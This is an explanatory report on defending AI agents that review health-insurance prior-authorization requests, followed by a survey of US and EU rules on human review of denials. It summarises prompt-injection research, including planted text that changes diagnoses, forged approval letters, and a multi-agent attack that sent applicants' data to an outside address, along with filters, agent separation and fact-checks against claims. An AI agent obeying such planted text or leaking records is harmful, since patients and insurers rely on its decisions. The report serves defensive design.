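The insurer already keeps a record of its approvals. When the form has to show whether the insurer has approved this injection before, the program surrounding the model should look that up by member number and procedure code and fill in the field. The model should have no tool for setting that field, so that a forged letter cannot change it.

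Checking an approval against the insurer's system does not catch a real approval that someone obtained by deception, because the system will confirm it. The check also fails to confirm genuine approvals from a patient's previous insurer, which a person would have to verify.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* proposes the same approach for clinical values. It describes a hospital application in which an image classifier estimated the probability of Covid-19 from a chest X-ray and a language model copied the estimate into the report, so planted text could change the reported value. The paper recommends that ordinary code insert the value after the model has finished and flag any sentence that contradicts it. This proposal has not been tested.

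#### Applying the coverage rule in code

Putting the decisive facts in fixed fields and leaving the six-week calculation to ordinary code also limits what planted text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends formats with no room for free text, because a field that accepts only a date cannot carry a planted instruction.

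The model that reads the document can still enter the wrong date. In one of their examples, a separate model reads each applicant's résumé and extracts a fixed set of facts. An applicant who plants a line in their résumé cannot lower another applicant's ranking, but can add years to their own recorded experience. Similarly, text planted in one patient's file could not affect other requests, but it could change two weeks of treatment to six.

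Some criteria cannot be recorded as structured fields. If a plan requires an "adequate" trial of treatment, deciding whether the trial was adequate takes judgement, so those requests have to go to a clinician.

#### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One way to achieve this is to fix the list of tool calls before the model opens any outside document. The list can come from the table of tasks and permitted tools that limits data access. A hidden instruction to email the chart to someone would then fail, because the list contains no email tool.

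*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that an attacker cannot add a tool call when the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In a coverage decision, one wrong answer is enough to trigger the plan's approval step.

A fixed plan also prevents the agent from following unexpected leads. If a note mentions physiotherapy at another practice, the agent cannot request those records unless the plan allows it.

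#### Separating reading from deciding

No agent should be able to both read outside documents and issue a decision. In the usual design, a quarantined model without tools reads the documents, and a privileged model that never sees the text can call tools. CaMeL, the best-known version, has the privileged model write a short program for the task. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), separate software then tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call.

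For the injection request, the reading agent would fill in the form using a login that cannot change a request's status. The code that approves requests would receive only the form.

This separation can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent summarised the data in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

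One proposed defense splits each message into trusted instructions and data that never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with the two-part messages.

On a different set of 112 multi-step tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The drop might be smaller in prior authorization, where the steps are known in advance.

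The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection. The tests also measured only whether an attacker could make agents take new actions, so the result of zero successful attacks does not cover wrong decisions caused by false data.

#### What these controls stopped in a medical workflow

*Why Trust Your Agent?* is the test closest to an insurer's situation. It started with a single agent that had every tool and wrote medical reports from synthetic patient records. The redesign split the work among four agents and gave each one only the data and tools it needed. It also assembled the model's instructions on the server, where users could not edit them, and screened incoming text for known attack phrases.

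The researcher ran 500 attacks on five small, inexpensive models. Attacks through a library of reference X-rays fell from 31% to 10%, and attacks through text fields in the patient's record fell from 42% to 25%. Grouping the same attacks by their goal shows where the improvement came from:

| Attacker's goal | Success, single agent | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data, misuse a tool or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
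| Change the diagnosis through the X-ray library | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The redesign almost eliminated attacks that needed a tool or data the agent no longer had. But writing a diagnosis was the agent's job, so an attacker who wanted a different diagnosis needed no extra permission. Two attacks written as physicians' notes, which told the agent what probability of Covid-19 to report, worked on every model in both versions.

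Retrieved X-ray notes reached the report writer only through another agent's structured output, while the record's text reached it directly. The researcher suggests this may explain why the redesign helped with the notes but not with the record. If so, that is a good reason to have the agent that reads the text pass its findings to the deciding agent in a structured form.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, though each report cost up to 20% more with four of the five models. The results do not show which control was responsible for most of the improvement. The list of permitted tools accounted for six of the 43 newly stopped attacks, and the text screening for at most six. Each attack ran once per model, one person scored them all, and nobody tested an attacker who adapted to the new design.

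### Zero-trust designs

Zero trust is a security approach in which no request gets access merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. Maiti applied it in four layers to the healthcare technology company's nine agents. The first three are the network allowlist, the separate program for passwords, and a sandbox that limits what an agent can do to its host machine. The fourth adds a header identifying each message's sender, labels outside content as untrusted, and gives the agent written rules, such as not to treat quoted text as commands.

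Maiti calls the fourth layer the "most brittle" because it works only if the model follows instructions. The other three layers work even if it doesn't, but they protect against theft and damage rather than wrong decisions. An agent could approve an injection because of a forged letter without using a stolen password or forbidden connection, so none of those three layers would block it.

Little evidence supports the full design. Maiti compared the layers with eleven documented case studies of agent behaviour and concluded that the layers directly address nine, but did not run attacks against the finished system. The company was still moving to the first three layers when Maiti wrote, so its 90 days of operation did not test them together.

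*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) proposes adding hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while a model processes it. This would protect patient data from someone with access to the server. The design has no measured results, and it would not help against a false page that arrives by the normal route.

### Defences that depend on the model

#### Whether agents catch each other's mistakes

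In October 2026, *The Model Knows Better* tested whether several agents discussing a case would notice planted text. It compared two medical systems with a single model on 591 medical exam questions. MDAgents gives each case to one simulated clinician or a team, depending on the case's difficulty. MedAgents has simulated specialists discuss each case until they agree.

Each attack added one passage to a patient's record to push the model toward a wrong answer. Two of the eight passages gave the model orders, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing a consensus among specialists. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from the correct one to the one the attacker wanted.

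| System and model | No defence | Boundary markers | PromptGuard 2 filter | PromptArmor filter | The researchers' checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 30.3% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 27.8% | 18.7% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 53.6% | 27.5% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

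Working together helped agents running on Qwen a little and made results worse for those running on Llama. Every agent read the same altered record, so none had a clean copy to compare it with. In the MDAgents teams running on Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without planted text and for almost two thirds of records with it. An insurer therefore gains little by adding agents that all read the same upload.

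#### Marking where each passage came from

The program can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This adds almost no overhead and blocks no legitimate work. But in the medical study it made attacks slightly more successful in four of the five setups.

Prompt-based defences do badly against a determined attacker. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) used a strong model to keep rewriting attacks with full knowledge of the defences. Marking the outside text still let 99% of attacks through, and repeating the user's task after the text let 95% through. This is a worst case, because a clinic trying to manipulate an insurer's agent would rarely know how that agent works.

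Wrong labels can make matters worse. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), correct labelling is a security requirement because training teaches models to give privileged text more influence.

Origin labels are more useful to people and ordinary code than to the model. If the program labels a fact "page 4 of the clinic's upload" and keeps that label through to the final form, the clinician can see that the fact did not come from the insurer.

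#### Filtering out planted instructions

A filter is usually a small model that scores each document before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an instruction. In the medical study, PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that used direct instructions but had no effect on the six that used persuasion. Flagged records were also left unanswered, so anyone able to add a page to a record could stall a request.

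Filters' false alarm rates vary widely. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen filters on harmless tool results from simulated workplaces and customer service desks. The share they wrongly flagged ranged from none to more than 90%. One filter classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with full confidence.

The table shows four of the filters. The first two columns show results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with each filter at its normal setting. For the last two columns, Liu adjusted the filters to flag only 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older test based on emails, tables and code.

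| Filter | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's results differ so much because its training data included complete BIPIA examples. A vendor's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will handle faxed clinic notes, which none of these tests included. An insurer should first measure any filter's false alarm rate on a few thousand of its own harmless documents. If each request has ten documents and false alarms occur independently, a 1% false alarm rate per document means the filter will wrongly flag almost one in ten harmless requests.

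Liu used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a particular filter would probably get more through.

#### Checking the first model with a second

When a model in the medical study had followed a planted passage, the researchers asked the same model to judge that passage separately against the patient's findings. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. They built their defence on this result:

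1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model determines whether any judgement supports the answer the system gave.
3. If one does, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings alone, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The program removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

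The defence reduced attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on unaltered records changed by less than half a percentage point. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

The defence also removes some true statements. With MDAgents and Qwen, adding a correct specialist opinion raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest questions, the defence lowered accuracy with the correct opinion from 83% to 52%. An insurer using such a checker could lose a specialist's correct explanation of why a patient cannot tolerate physiotherapy. The insurer should therefore show the clinician any statements the checker rejects instead of deleting them.

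For coverage decisions, the main limitation is that the defence accepts findings as given. It might reject an unsupported opinion that the patient needs the injection now, but it would accept "the patient attended nine sessions" without checking, because the labelling rules treat completed events as findings.

#### Training models to rank instructions by source

Companies that make models also train them to prioritize instructions by source, with the company's own first, then those from the application's developer, the user, and tool results. If a scanned page contains an instruction to approve a request but the insurer's instructions prohibit approval, a well-trained model ignores the instruction on the page.

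Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way in *IH-Challenge*, using conflicts that another model generated during training. The share of tests in which GPT-5-Mini kept to the right priority rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, but it scored slightly lower on chat quality and user preference.

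Training a model to ignore planted instructions does little against persuasion. A forged approval letter, for example, doesn't give an order, so there is no instruction for the model to ignore. The medical study tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way. Used on its own, it still changed its answer in 48.9% of attacks, compared with 52.2% for ordinary Llama, and its accuracy on unaltered records was about seven points lower.

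The newest models do very well on public prompt injection tests, but stronger automated attackers can still succeed against them, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

### Checking facts against independent records

Suppose the clinic uploads a false discharge letter reporting seven weeks of physiotherapy. The insurer would still approve the injection even if all the defences above worked perfectly. The letter contains no instructions for a filter to find and triggers no unusual tool call. The reading agent puts the letter's dates in the correct fields, and they fit the rest of the record because the clinic wrote most of it.

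To catch the false letter, the insurer has to compare it with something the clinic did not supply:

| Outside check | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's claims history | Whether a practice billed for physiotherapy, and for which dates | Sessions the patient paid for, recent sessions not yet billed, and bills for sessions that never happened |
| Pharmacy records | Whether the patient collected prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs | Drugs bought without a prescription, and whether the patient took any of them |
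| Digital signature on the document | Who issued it, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether its contents are true |
| Telephone call to the physiotherapy practice | Whether the patient attended, and for how long | Mistakes or lies by the practice |

A check is more reliable when it is independent of the letter and its sender. Calling the pain clinic that sent the letter can reveal that someone else inserted a page, but not that the clinic itself made a false statement. The physiotherapy practice is a better source because it gains nothing from the injection. Staff should get the practice's phone number from the insurer's directory, since a forged letter can list a false number.

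The insurer can automate the claims check and save calls for cases where the records disagree or are missing. The claims and pharmacy queries should return only the relevant dates and treatments, and should go through the same data-access gates as any other tool call. A missing claim should never count as proof that the patient skipped treatment. None of the security studies above measured how many false facts such checks would catch, so an insurer would have to test them on its own past requests.

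### The injection case with the defences in place

Return to the patient who has had only two weeks of physiotherapy, paid for by the insurer. The program now reads earlier approvals from the insurer's own system, one agent fills in the form, and separate code applies the six-week rule and compares the dates with the claims history. The clinic's upload could still contain any of the following:

| What the upload contains | What happens |
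|---|---|
| A forged letter showing that the insurer has approved the injection | The program finds no such approval, leaves the field at "none" and flags the letter |
| A hidden line telling the agent to send the chart elsewhere | The reading agent has no tool that can send it |
| A hidden line telling the agent to count the treatment as six weeks | The agent may enter false dates, but the claims show two weeks, so a clinician gets the case |
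| A false discharge letter covering seven weeks | The agent copies the dates correctly, but the claims again show two weeks, so a clinician gets the case |
| The same false letter, from a practice that also billed for the missing sessions | The letter and the claims agree, and the insurer wrongly approves the injection |

Getting a false request through now takes the help of a second business and a series of false bills that an investigator can trace, which is much harder than adding a page to an upload. The insurer is still exposed if an earlier approval was a mistake, because its own system will list that approval as valid. The insurer also cannot verify some facts. If the criterion requires that physiotherapy brought no relief, the only evidence may be what the patient told the clinic.

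The checks also flag requests from honest patients. If a patient paid cash for seven weeks of physiotherapy, their letter is true but there are no claims to support it, so the software cannot easily tell their request from one with a forged letter. The request goes to a person, who can call the practice, and the patient waits longer for the injection.

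## Deciding which steps need human approval

When the claims history does not support a clinic's letter, the insurer can choose whether to send the injection request to a person. US law requires a person's involvement only when care is denied on medical grounds, and that rule depends on who pays for the patient's coverage and where the patient lives.

### The federal minimum

The clearest rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans and has been in force since January 2024. These plans may use AI to help decide coverage, but they must base medical necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual" (quoted in Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any medical denial. In the injection case, a plan could not deny the request just because most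 patients with similar back pain get better without an injection. It would have to consider what this patient has tried.

The regulation for Medicaid managed care plans, which are private plans that states pay to cover Medicaid patients, is older and does not mention AI. eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services* requires "an individual who has appropriate expertise" to make any decision to deny a request or to approve less than the provider asked for. If the clinic requests three injections, that individual, not the agent, must make any decision to approve only one. The regulation also forbids plans from paying reviewers in ways that reward denials.

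"An individual" presumably means a human being, but the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, wants the government to state this explicitly. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) makes two non-binding recommendations. The first is to issue guidance stating that automated tools alone may not make adverse determinations, and that a person with suitable expertise must authorise any denial a tool proposes. The second is to extend the requirement to fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly.

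Employer plans have the loosest rule. They must give each claim a "full and fair" review, but this duty does not specify who must make the first decision. The Department of Labor's claims rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial that involved medical judgement, but not when the plan first denies the claim.

State law often cannot fill that gap. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims and hires an insurer only to run the plan. Federal benefits law generally exempts these plans from state insurance laws, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI laws on claims review. An agent could therefore process identical injection requests for two patients, only one of whom is protected by state law.

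### What state laws add

Some state laws prohibit using AI as the sole basis for a denial, and others require a clinician to make the decision. Suppose the agent recommends denying the injection and a claims clerk with no medical training agrees. The insurer could argue that this satisfies the first kind of law, but it violates the second because no clinician made the decision. Many states now impose both requirements.

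The table covers the main laws on AI in coverage review. A dash means the law adds no clinician requirement, though an older law in the same state may have one.

| State and law | In force | Clinician's role in a medical denial | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues decides | Not the sole means to deny, delay or modify care |
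| Texas SB 815 | 1 September 2025 | — | May not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | — | May not replace a provider's judgement, and must use the patient's own history |
| Nebraska LB 77 | 1 January 2026 | A physician or clinical peer decides | Not the sole basis to deny, delay or modify care |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | A licensed physician or other health professional decides | Not the sole means to deny, delay or modify care |
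| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial, using independent judgement | The director may not rely solely on any other source |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides | May do the initial review, but not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | A physician or other licensed professional decides | Must use the patient's own history and circumstances |
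| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews the denial | No denial on AI output alone |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified person reviews the request, with a clinical peer taking part | May not supersede the clinical peer's judgement |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Whoever denies must use independent medical judgement | The reviewer may not rely solely on any other source |

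A clinical peer is usually a clinician in the same or a similar field to the one who requested the care.

Texas has the strictest wording, though the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that the law still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. A clinician who denies the injection after reading the agent's finding of "criterion not met" may have let AI "partly" make the decision. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* reads the law more loosely, as a ban on automated denials without human oversight. Until a court or regulator settles the question, it would be more cautious in Texas to have the agent list the facts and their sources without recommending a denial.

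Washington requires the reviewer to look at the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would probably not meet that standard. Arizona and Utah try to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring independent judgement, although a statute can't ensure that a reviewer really checks.

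The laws also affect what the insurer must record. Iowa requires the insurer to attest to the reviewer's qualifications when it tells the provider about a denial or downgrade. Washington requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials to the patient too, and to report the percentage of denials that AI aided. Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether AI was involved in adverse decisions. The workflow should therefore record who made each decision and what the agent contributed, since an insurer would struggle to reconstruct that later.

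Older laws that don't mention AI can have much the same effect. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* lists several that require a clinician to make or approve denials, including laws in New York, Kentucky, Michigan and New Jersey. An insurer that checks only for laws with "artificial intelligence" in the title will miss them. A company working in many states may find it simplest to have a suitably qualified clinician make every medical denial, including those for self-insured employers.

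### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy in place of many state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, the president signed an executive order creating a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration has since published a framework in which it asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protection and fraud laws alone.

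The National Health Law Program points out that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute, or the government would have to persuade a court. In May 2026, KFF called it an open question whether federal law could displace state consumer protections in this area. That same month, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) noted that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on healthcare AI. States have kept legislating, and Georgia enacted its law five months after the executive order.

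An insurer would gain little by removing its clinicians in the hope that the state laws will be overridden. The Medicare Advantage and Medicaid rules are federal, so they would still apply. A federal statute overriding state AI laws might also leave in place older state laws that require a clinician without mentioning AI.

### How European rules differ

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but they can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. The GDPR does not require the human who intervenes to be a clinician.

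In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to refuse the injection might count as the decision if the reviewer almost always follows it. US laws that apply only when AI is the sole basis for a decision leave more room to argue that any human involvement is enough.

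The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems by people who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it. The high-risk list includes AI that evaluates eligibility for public healthcare services on a public authority's behalf, which would probably cover an agent reviewing injections for a public insurer. For private health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing, so it is less clear whether coverage review counts as high-risk.

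An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

### Why the law guards denials and not approvals

Most of the US rules require a person to make denials but let software approve requests. In Illinois, only a clinician may find that a service is not medically necessary, but Holland & Knight notes that an "accredited automated process" may certify that it is. Washington also lets algorithms approve requests if they account for the patient's circumstances. MACPAC found that some states and Medicaid plans already approve requests without human review.

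#### The case for automating approvals

The main reason to let an agent approve requests without waiting for a clinician is speed. Technology vendors cited by MACPAC report a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, compared with federal limits of several days. These vendors sell the software, but even a much slower agent would save time. A patient whose request plainly meets the criteria gains nothing by waiting for a clinician to agree.

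Mistaken denials also seem to do more harm on average than mistaken approvals, although this is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result. A denial can keep a patient from care that their own clinician ordered, whereas a mistaken approval at least follows that clinician's judgement. MACPAC also cites a Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage, which found that one plan's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 as the plan introduced automation. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, but it helps explain why legislators concentrated on denials.

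#### The case against

The ordering clinician is a weaker safeguard when the clinic profits from the procedure. A spinal injection carries some risk and is irreversible. Other plan members also pay for unnecessary care through their premiums.

Manipulated context adds to the problem, because outsiders who forge letters or plant text usually want an approval, and most state laws allow an insurer to issue one without human review. Any estimate of how often this would happen is a guess. But providers committed fraud long before AI, and an agent that approves requests in seconds would let a dishonest clinic try many variations with little effort.

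Wrong approvals are also hard to find. Suppose an agent approves 7,000 injection requests a year by itself and 1% of them are wrong. None of those 70 patients is likely to appeal. If a clinician rereads a random 5% of the approvals, the sample will include three or four mistakes on average. That may be enough to reveal a problem, but most of the 70 wrong approvals would remain uncorrected.

Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 2026, is one of the few laws aimed at the party seeking payment. According to Silverboard and colleagues, it bars providers from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional has reviewed them. It covers claims for payment, so it may not apply to a letter asking for prior authorization.

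The argument for speed is strongest for cheap, low-risk services such as a routine scan or a walking frame. It is weaker for an invasive procedure, where the insurer has more reason to confirm the facts before approving.

### What insurers, physicians and patient advocates want

The plans MACPAC interviewed stressed that their tools do not deny requests and that a human reviews every denial. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, according to KFF. Insurers mostly object to the number and timing of the rules. Some plans told MACPAC that they hesitate to automate because they lack federal guidance, and MACPAC adds that differing state laws can cause confusion and compliance costs. When state insurance legislators considered a model law on AI in claims in 2025, industry representatives called it premature.

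The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, supported guardrails at the same meeting. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, 61% of physicians in the association's 2024 survey were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials, though this figure doesn't show whether denials actually increased.

Patient advocates at the National Health Law Program accept that AI approvals can reduce delays, but they regard automated denials as the greatest danger to patients' access to care. They also fear that federal pressure will lead states to adopt reforms that are "easier for payers to evade". A class action filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealthcare used an AI model with a 90% error rate to override physicians' judgement about elderly patients' care. In February 2025, a federal court let the contract claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations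 are true.

All three groups concentrate on denials. Physicians and patients want approvals quickly, and insurers can review approvals without a law requiring it. An insurer should therefore not expect the public debate, or any resulting laws, to specify which approvals need human review.

### Four questions for the remaining steps

The law settles who makes a medical denial. For each other step, the insurer can ask:

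1. Is the outcome adverse to the patient? Delays count, as well as refusals.
2. Can the insurer undo it?
3. Would anyone notice an error?
4. Could someone with an interest in the outcome have shaped what the agent read?

No regulator prescribes this test. It is an inference from the laws, which protect patients from adverse outcomes, and from the attacks on agents, which exploit errors that nobody notices. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses similar reasoning when it decides what companies may try out on patients. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to allow a pilot as the possible harm grows and gets harder to undo.

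An adverse outcome should go to a qualified person every time. A step that is hard to undo, and where an error would go unnoticed, needs either a person or a fixed rule. If an interested party could have shaped the input, the rule has to rely on records that party did not supply. Other steps can run automatically, with a log. Applied to the injection request, the test gives these results:

| Step | Adverse to the patient? | Can the insurer undo it? | Would anyone notice an error? | Could an interested party shape the input? | Who or what approves it |
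|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening records | It can expose private data | No | Only with a good log | Yes | A fixed rule, with a named person for exceptions |
| Summarising | Only if someone relies on it | Yes, until then | Often not, especially an omission | Yes | Nobody, but whoever decides opens the sources |
| Requesting documents | Yes, if it delays care | Not the lost days | Yes, the clinic would | Rarely | Automatic once, then a person |
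| Approving | Not usually | Only before the injection | Rarely | Yes | A fixed rule if independent records agree, otherwise a clinician |
| Denying, or approving less than requested | Yes | On appeal, after a delay | Sometimes, but few patients appeal | Less often | A clinician, always |
| Closing the case for missing papers | Yes, in effect | Yes, but the patient loses time | Not reliably | Less often | A person who has searched the upload |
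| Writing to the record | Possibly, in a later case | Only partly, because copies spread | Rarely | Yes | A fixed rule for simple fields, a person for clinical statements |

#### Opening, summarising and asking for documents

Human approval is a poor safeguard for opening records, even though this step scores badly on every question. The agent may make dozens of tool calls for a single request, and a person asked to approve each one would soon stop reading them. A pre-execution gate with a fixed list of permitted records works better, with a person handling only the exceptions.

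Summaries don't need separate approval, because a reviewer who approves a summary without opening the chart has checked very little. The check should happen when someone uses the summary to make a decision.

Asking the clinic for more documents can delay a decision by weeks. Medicaid managed care plans normally have seven days to decide a standard request, but they can take up to 14 more if they need information and can justify the extension if the state asks. An agent that overlooks a physiotherapist's letter already in the file and asks for it again could help turn a seven-day wait into a 21-day one. Several state laws also bar using AI as the sole basis for delaying care on medical grounds, and repeated document requests might fall under them. Letting the agent send one request automatically seems reasonable if it can name what is missing, but a person should review the file before it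 sends a second.

#### Closing a case for missing papers

Insurers often treat closing a case over missing paperwork as an administrative decision, and KFF notes that state AI laws do not necessarily cover such decisions. The Medicaid regulation is broader, since it refers to "any decision to deny" a request, but MACPAC's proposed clarification is limited to medical necessity. Letting an agent close incomplete cases by itself may therefore be legal in many places.

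When an agent closes a case because papers are missing, the result for the patient is the same as a denial. For example, the discharge letter might be on page 31 of a badly scanned upload, where the agent doesn't find it. Closing the case then turns a summarising error into a refusal that no clinician has seen, and the patient may not even know there is anything to appeal. This is probably the easiest way for an insurer to unintentionally break its promise that software never denies care. A person should search the upload before the case closes, and if the missing papers bear on medical necessity, a clinician should make the decision.

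#### Approving and writing to the record

Ordinary code can approve the injection if the insurer's own claims show six weeks of physiotherapy. If the only evidence is the clinic's letter, a clinician or trained staff member should check the letter first.

Some expensive or risky services may warrant a clinician's approval even when the records agree. An insurer can start with a short list of services that the agent may approve and add to it as evidence accumulates.

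An agent's entries in a patient record can influence decisions long after the case closes. The agent can safely record on its own that a letter arrived on 4 May. But a sentence such as "patient has failed conservative treatment" is a clinical judgement, and a later reader may take it as established. A person should sign such statements, and the entry should name the source document. In a hospital, where the same record guides treatment, the treating clinician is best placed to sign.

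### Starting with full review and loosening it

Under staged autonomy, an insurer can have a clinician approve every injection at first, then let the agent approve more of them alone as it proves reliable.

Utah is testing physician review of AI-written prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI can write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The second stage covers 500 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI issues these prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third stage, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

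To keep the task narrow, Utah lets the AI choose only from approved topical treatments and requires it to turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant, or has severe acne. A physician must approve the start of treatment, whereas most insurance laws require a physician for denials. Utah treated prescribing as the risky decision because a wrong prescription affects the patient directly.

#### What has to happen before review loosens

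The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a somewhat stricter procedure for these pilots. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. For a pilot to advance, the AI and the physicians must agree at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI must not miss any case that its rules should have blocked. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. The accounts differ on how many physicians review prescriptions and how often. The signed agreement, which Utah publishes, binds the company.

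A system that misses a benchmark does not advance. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, the system goes back to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. An insurer copying the design should keep the return to full review, because staff are likely to find it easier to loosen review than to tighten it again.

Utah also changed when review becomes lighter in its earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The threshold used to be 250 prescriptions in total, but now it is 250 for each group of medicines. Likewise, a good record on knee scans should not count toward letting the insurer's agent approve spinal injections.

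#### Objections to the Utah pilots

Physicians raised concerns early on about the renewal pilot's risk to patients, as Nolan reported in January in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter raising concerns, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI policy office now meets regularly with a working group from the board.

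Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. An insurer's agent might raise fewer questions about device review because it decides on payment, but a state's permission would not excuse it from Medicare or Medicaid rules.

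#### How much a clean record proves

A hundred correct cases in a row are too few to show that the AI's error rate is very low. If its true error rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. A run of 500 correct cases would rule out error rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. A high agreement rate can also leave many disagreements. If clinicians agreed with 95% of an agent's decisions on 10,000 injection requests, they would disagree with 500 of them. The insurer would need to know whether those disagreements concerned billing details or patients who should not have had the injection.

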